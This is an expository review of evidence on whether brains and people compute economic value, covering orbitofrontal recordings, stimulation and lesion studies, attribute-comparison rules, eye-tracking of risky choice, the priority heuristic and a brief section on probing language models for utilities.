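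The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one of the juices on offer. In others it varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and in a third group with which juice it chose. The activity didn't depend on which side a juice appeared on or how the monkey moved to choose it. Neurons for the chosen value combine type and amount, so in the session described above, such a neuron would respond about equally to one unit of A and four units of B.

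An agent that values each option separately should give an option the same value whatever the alternative is. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that orbitofrontal neurons' responses to a juice typically stayed the same when the other juice on offer changed. But Tremblay and Schultz (1999) found that neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Hayden and Niv think most findings are like Tremblay and Schultz's. If so, the neurons may register the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared.

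### Would attribute comparison produce the same signals?

Piantadosi and Hayden proved that their relative-difference rule picks the gamble with the higher product of probability and prize. They also simulated what an experimenter might see in a brain that used the rule. Over a large number of choices between two gambles, with probabilities and prizes drawn evenly from 0 to 1, they recorded the gap between the gambles on the attribute that decided each choice. This gap never combines a probability with a prize, but its correlation with the difference in expected value was 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the first gamble's probability. An experimenter who averaged over many trials could therefore mistake a neuron that encodes the gap for one that encodes value.

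Single trials can separate the two signals. When the agent compares 50 dollars for sure with a 60% chance of 100 dollars, it chooses by probability, and the gap in probability is 0.4. The gap is the same if the uncertain prize is 50 dollars instead. But the difference in expected utility is 0.10 in the first choice and 0.28 in the second, so a neuron that encodes value differences should respond differently to the two choices. Under the rule, the brain should also behave differently when the agent chooses by probability than when it chooses by prize, and Piantadosi and Hayden suggest looking for this difference.

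Padoa-Schioppa replied that most of the evidence for value signals comes from choices between different kinds of goods, such as juices, whose flavours he thinks have no common scale. Piantadosi and Hayden answered that the agent could look up a number for each flavour in a stored table. Suppose the table gives 4.1 for juice A and 1 for juice B, a relative difference of 1.22, and the agent follows whichever relative difference is larger, flavour or amount. Between one unit of A and three of B, the relative difference in amount is 1, so the agent goes by flavour and takes A. Between one unit of A and five of B, it is 1.33, so the agent goes by amount and takes B. An agent that compared total values, 4.1 against 3 and then 4.1 against 5, would make the same choices.

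The reply shows that the rule can produce the monkeys' choices. But the rule less easily explains the activity of the neurons for the chosen value, which reflects flavour and amount together.

Piantadosi and Hayden also rearrange the comparison between Padoa-Schioppa's lottery tickets, which have a price as well as a probability and a prize. Let P, R and C be the two tickets' average probability, prize and price, and let p, r and c be half the differences between them. The first ticket is better when

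p/P + r/R > c/(PR).

Suppose the first ticket costs 20 dollars and gives a 50% chance of winning 100 dollars, and the second costs 5 dollars and gives a 40% chance of winning 80 dollars. The left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.19, so the first ticket is better. Its net value is also higher, at 30 dollars against 27. The agent never calculates either net value, but it does have to multiply the average probability by the average prize, which comes close to valuing a typical ticket.

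### Is there a common scale at all?

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain normally puts options on a single numerical scale. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that affects choices, including attention, habit and planned movements, will be correlated with the inferred value. They call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem", because there is no independent standard for checking the inferred values.

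They compare the brain with a swarm of bees choosing a new home. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and not very accurately. Scouts that like a site race those from other sites to recruit followers. A scout's signal is correlated with the overall value of its site, though no bee has worked out that value.

Experiments with few options also make it hard to tell whether neurons encode value on a scale or a separate label for each option. In a 2016 study by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, pictures stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml. As a monkey looked at a picture, a computer could identify the amount from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex with better than chance accuracy. It could have done this even if the neurons encoded four separate labels instead of four points on a scale.

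Hayden and Niv propose showing a monkey two pictures together for the first time, each promising 0.1 ml of juice. If the neurons respond as they do to a single picture that promises 0.2 ml, a learned label can't explain the response. They knew of no one who had run this test. Neurons that register only the amount of juice would respond this way too, so a better version would combine two different juices. Hayden and Niv also want the response to stay the same when mere exposure to an option makes the monkey choose it more often. This requirement is less convincing, because exposure may make the option more valuable to the monkey.

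In reply, defenders of value signals can cite *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* (2023), in which monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded in line with the monkeys' preferences between bundles, and as few as ten neurons were enough to predict choices with 80% accuracy. After a monkey had its fill of one reward, the responses changed along with its preferences. This is hard to explain with a signal for one attribute, but the preferences were still inferred from choices.

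*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* (2022) argues that recordings can avoid this circularity. Once experimenters have identified value neurons in one setting, they can use those neurons to measure value in another. For example, if a monkey favours whichever juice it saw second, they can check whether the monkey values that juice more or the bias arises after valuation. The method is useful if the neurons do encode value, but Hayden and Niv dispute that they do.

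The 2023 review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* also questions the common scale, although it reports that activity in one frontal area varies with the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces.

### Stimulation and damage

An experimenter can learn more by interfering with the neurons. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices.

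In the first experiment, two monkeys saw one offer and then the other. A strong current during the first offer biased their choices towards the second (29 sessions). A strong current during the second offer biased their choices towards the first and made them more variable (25 sessions). Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen. But disrupting a mere description of the offer, such as "three units of B", might have had the same effect.

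The second experiment tested a prediction based on how these neurons adapt to the range of values in a session. If the values of juice A run from 0 to 10 and those of juice B from 0 to 5, the same increase in firing represents twice as much added value in A's neurons as in B's. A weak current that slightly increases the firing of both groups should therefore bias choices toward the juice with the wider range. In 97 sessions with two monkeys, the bias was strongly correlated with the difference between the ranges.

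Attention or habit would not obviously produce this pattern, so the result is good evidence that the monkeys' choices depend on a graded signal for each juice. It doesn't show that the signal is a value, because within one session the value of juice A rises with its amount, and neurons that tracked only the amount would produce the same bias. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of offers without changing their values.

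Evidence from brain damage is mixed. Padoa-Schioppa cites a 2011 study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues, who found that people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes were more likely to make choices that no utility function fits. But Barack (2025) explains in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* that monkeys with orbitofrontal damage can match healthy monkeys at learning which objects bring rewards. They also remember what they learned before the damage. They typically go wrong when a reward's value changes. A healthy monkey that has eaten its fill of peanuts stops choosing the object that brings peanuts, while a monkey with damage to the central part of the region tends to keep choosing it.

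Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, likewise point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices whose rewards they have already experienced. Perhaps an animal makes familiar choices by consulting something like a stored table, and works out a value only when the table is out of date. If so, the animal uses more than one procedure.

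Experiments on rodents have also produced conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports no effect on choice, while *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) reports that switching off the orbitofrontal cortex changed the animals' relative values and made their choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of such studies as conflicting.

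According to Barack, defenders of value signals reply that values for learning differ from values for choice. Others now think that the region represents the situation an animal is in, such as which of two rules applies, and that value is only one part of this. That theory has difficulties too, because monkeys with extensive damage to the region performed normally in a task that required them to track an unstated strategy. Barack calls the debate "lively and ongoing".

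### Utilities inside language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 written descriptions and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then trained a linear formula, called a *probe*, to predict these utilities from a model's activations. In small models the probe did little better than chance, but in large ones it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that large models represent utilities internally. The main objection is that a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, as Yonatan Belinkov explained in a 2022 review of the method. For example, if a model's activations encoded how pleasant each description sounds, a probe could use that information to predict the fitted utilities, even if the model chose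 by comparing the two descriptions point by point. To rule this out, an experimenter could alter the relevant activations and see whether the choices change as predicted, much as Ballesta and colleagues did with monkeys.

### What people look at

Researchers can record which information a person looks at, and in what order. Suppose a screen shows a choice between a 100% chance of 50 dollars and a 60% chance of 100 dollars. Someone who multiplies each prize by its probability should look back and forth between the 60% and the 100 dollars, while someone who compares attributes should look from one probability to the other and from one prize to the other.

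Amos Arieli, Yaniv Ben-Ami and Ariel Rubinstein tracked people's eye movements in *Tracking Decision Makers under Uncertainty* (2011). They included problems where it was clear how people would decide, to learn which eye movements went with each procedure. In choices between lotteries, they found little evidence that people rely only on expected-utility calculations. People often compared prizes and probabilities separately, especially when multiplying them was difficult.

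In *Is Making a Risky Choice Based on a Weighting and Adding Process?*, Yin Su, Shu Li and colleagues (2013) compared people's eye movements during choice and calculation. In the baseline task, people multiplied each outcome by its probability and added the products. Eye movements resembled those in the baseline task when people chose a gamble that would be played many times, but not when it would be played only once. People may therefore weight and add when the average payoff obviously matters, and use another procedure in the single choices that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are about.

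The something else doesn't seem to be a very simple rule either. The best-known candidate is the *priority heuristic*, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. For gambles with no losses, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the smallest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
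3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

The heuristic produces the Allais choices. In the first question, A's smallest prize is 100 million and B's is nothing, so the agent takes A at the first step. In the second question, the smallest prize is nothing in both options, and its chances of 89% and 90% are too close to settle the choice, so the agent goes on to the third step and takes D. But an agent using the heuristic also takes 50 dollars for sure over a 99% chance of 100 dollars.

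Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch (2008) ran three studies with questions on which the priority heuristic and prospect theory predict different choices. People's choices, decision times and information search all conflicted with the heuristic. It predicted choices well only where prospect theory made the same prediction, so its earlier successes may have come from questions on which the two predictions matched.

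Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold (2011) then tracked people's eyes during 40 choices between gambles with two outcomes each. Again, every measure was evidence against the heuristic, and people seemed to trade good features off against bad ones. Prospect theory, which uses weighted sums, described the choices well, but the eye movements didn't look like people deliberately calculating those sums. Glöckner and Herbold concluded that people combine the information partly automatically.

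Other results don't clearly support either side. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues, including the three inventors of the heuristic, reported in 2013 that the way people moved between gambles as they searched fit the heuristic better than weighting and adding, but how often they looked at each number fit neither. In *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* (2016), Neil Stewart, Frouke Hermens and William Matthews found that eye movements hardly varied between questions or over the course of a choice. People tended to choose the gamble they had looked at more, and this tendency depended little on the numbers. The leading theories, including Stewart's own decision by sampling, predict a more complex pattern.

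Lesley Fellows (2006) asked three groups to choose between apartments by uncovering facts such as rent and noise level: 13 people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, 11 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 21 healthy people. The first group tended to go through one apartment at a time, while the other two mostly compared the apartments one attribute at a time. If the lower middle part gave each option a single value, one might have expected damage there to make people less inclined to search by option.

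Search patterns are indirect evidence in any case. Someone can read both probabilities, then both prizes, and multiply afterwards from memory.

### Response times and errors

People usually take longer to choose between options that are close in value. This doesn't show whether they value each option or compare the options attribute by attribute, because the relative differences in probability and utility are also closest to each other when the expected utilities are nearly equal.

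Dividing both probabilities by ten could show whether an agent compares expected utilities or relative differences in payoff and probability. The choice between 50 dollars for sure and a 60% chance of 100 dollars becomes a choice between a 10% chance of 50 and a 6% chance of 100. If 50 dollars has utility 0.5 and 100 dollars has utility 1, the gap in expected utility shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01. The relative differences stay at 0.50 for payoff and 0.40 for probability. An agent that compares expected utilities with some random error should be slower and make more mistakes on the second question, while one that compares relative differences should do equally well on both.

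This prediction depends on how the errors arise. If the first agent rescales its values to fit the available options, as some neurons appear to do, the smaller gap may not make choosing harder, and the two agents will again look alike.
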